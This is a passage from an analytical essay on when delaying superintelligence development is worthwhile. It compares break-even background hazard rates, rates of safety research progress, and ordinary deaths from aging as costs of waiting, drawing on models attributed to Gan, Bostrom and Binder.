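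When the estimated benefit of delay is much larger, the choice of λ does not change the recommendation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of AI takeover, and a government cap on each company's risk lowers that to about 40 percent. Gan models the cap as a 12-month pause. In that model, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 25 to 60 percent, and is worthwhile unless the chance of a background catastrophe during the year exceeds 58 percent.

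The pause may not account for all of the improvement, since the cap would also push companies toward safer designs and closer monitoring. Even if the extra time alone raised the chance of success only from 25 to 26 percent, the break-even hazard would still be nearly 4 percent a year.

### Uncertainty about safety progress

These results depend on δ, which is at least as uncertain as λ. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that today's models provide a lot of evidence. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

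Disagreement about δ can be very large. As described earlier, one commenter thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the AI risk. If that risk starts at 20 percent, a five-year pause that halves it would be worthwhile at any λ below about 2.4 percent a year. A critic of delay has given the hypothetical example of a five-year pause that lowers existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, which would be worthwhile only if λ were below 0.00025 percent a year. These two break-even hazards differ by a factor of almost 10,000, while the highest and lowest published hazards in the first table differ by a factor of about 140.

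A lower δ doesn't always mean a shorter wait. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow progress both favor early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the AI risk and slow progress removes too little to justify waiting. Binder's rule gives the same pattern. At λ = 0.1 percent and an initial AI risk of 20 percent, the best wait is about 7 years with brisk progress, 30 with moderate progress, 79 with very slow progress and zero with glacial progress.

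The longest waits in the first table also assume that research keeps removing 10 percent of the remaining risk every year for half a century or more. If progress instead stops after 20 years, with the AI risk at 2.7 percent, waiting is worthwhile until then at any λ below 0.28 percent, and not worthwhile afterwards at any λ above zero. The estimates from the 2008 survey, Ord, the experts and the superforecasters would then all lead to a recommended wait of 20 years. Much of the apparent sensitivity to λ therefore comes from assuming steady progress for so long.

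Binder also assumes that an aligned system would end all background risk, but this assumption matters less. If the system would end only half of that risk, the recommended delay is about seven years longer.

### Ordinary deaths as a cost of delay

An analyst who counts deaths from aging and disease among people now alive will usually recommend a much shorter delay. With an initial AI risk of 20 percent and moderate safety progress, the best delay in Bostrom's model is 8.1 months, compared with 30 years under Binder's rule at λ = 0.1 percent.

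The 8.1-month figure depends heavily on Bostrom's simplified death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which is too high for a short delay. With a constant rate of 1 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight to nine years. This is close to the result for λ = 1 percent in the first table, because the two rules have nearly the same form.

Background hazards make little difference to Bostrom's result. Adding an existential hazard of 0.1 percent to the 2.5 percent death rate would shorten the wait from about eight months to about four. But under Binder's rule, raising λ from 0.001 percent to 0.1 percent shortens the wait by 46 years.

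For people who care about both those now alive and later generations, the importance of λ depends on how much worse they think an existential catastrophe is than the deaths of everyone alive today. About 0.76 percent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, and an existential catastrophe is ten times as bad as everyone now alive dying, a year of those deaths counts roughly as much as a λ of 0.076 percent. That is close to Ord's hazard and more than nine times the superforecasters' total. Adding 0.076 percentage points to both figures would reduce the difference between the recommended waits from 24 years to about 7.

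Ordinary deaths outweigh Ord's hazard if an existential catastrophe is less than about eight times as bad, and outweigh the superforecasters' total hazard if it is less than about 95 times as bad. The choice of λ therefore matters most to people who give great weight to future generations and are either considering a long delay or deciding when to end one after the AI risk has become small.

### Reporting a break-even hazard

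An analyst can avoid much of the dispute about sources by reporting the λ at which the recommendation would change. With an AI risk of 20 percent and moderate safety progress, another year of delay is worthwhile unless λ exceeds 2.5 percent, about 15 times the highest hazard derived from the long-run sources. A reader can accept that conclusion without deciding between Ord and the superforecasters. The threshold falls as AI becomes safer, to 0.79 percent after 10 years, 0.28 percent after 20 and 0.10 percent after 30. The choice of source would begin to affect the recommendation only after about 25 years.

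The same method can show how far a delay must reduce the AI risk to be worthwhile. In another online discussion, a commenter assumed a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and an AI risk of 10 percent, and concluded that a ten-year delay makes sense if it would bring the AI risk below 9 percent. With the same assumptions, Binder's model gives a threshold of 9.1 percent. Readers can then use their own estimates of the pace of research to judge whether ten years would be enough to reduce the risk that far.

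Gan takes a similar approach to safety progress. In the paper's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk from AI under a fixed ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Gan calculates how productive safety research must be to guarantee both. The guarantee is impossible if research might be less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and achievable if research is certain to be at least 69 percent as productive. Between those values, the answer is unknown. With only a single estimate of productivity, the regulator would not know how far the estimate could be wrong before the guarantee failed.

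Before comparing a break-even hazard with a published λ, an analyst should add any other harm that builds up during the wait. Wars and pandemics that leave humanity alive but worsen the governance of AI could, on the guesses described earlier, do as much harm as 0.1 percent of λ. Adding this to the superforecasters' total would cut the best wait from 55 years to 29, slightly less than the wait from Ord's figure alone. The danger from AI models already in use could matter even more. In Gan's scenario it starts at about 2.8 percent a year, already above the 2.5 percent break-even. (A pause still pays there, because safety research is much faster.)

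A break-even hazard depends on the assumed AI risk and rate of safety progress. At an AI risk of 5 percent and very slow progress, it is 0.053 percent a year. This falls between the XPT experts' hazard and Ord's higher one, so in this case the choice of source would determine whether to wait another year.
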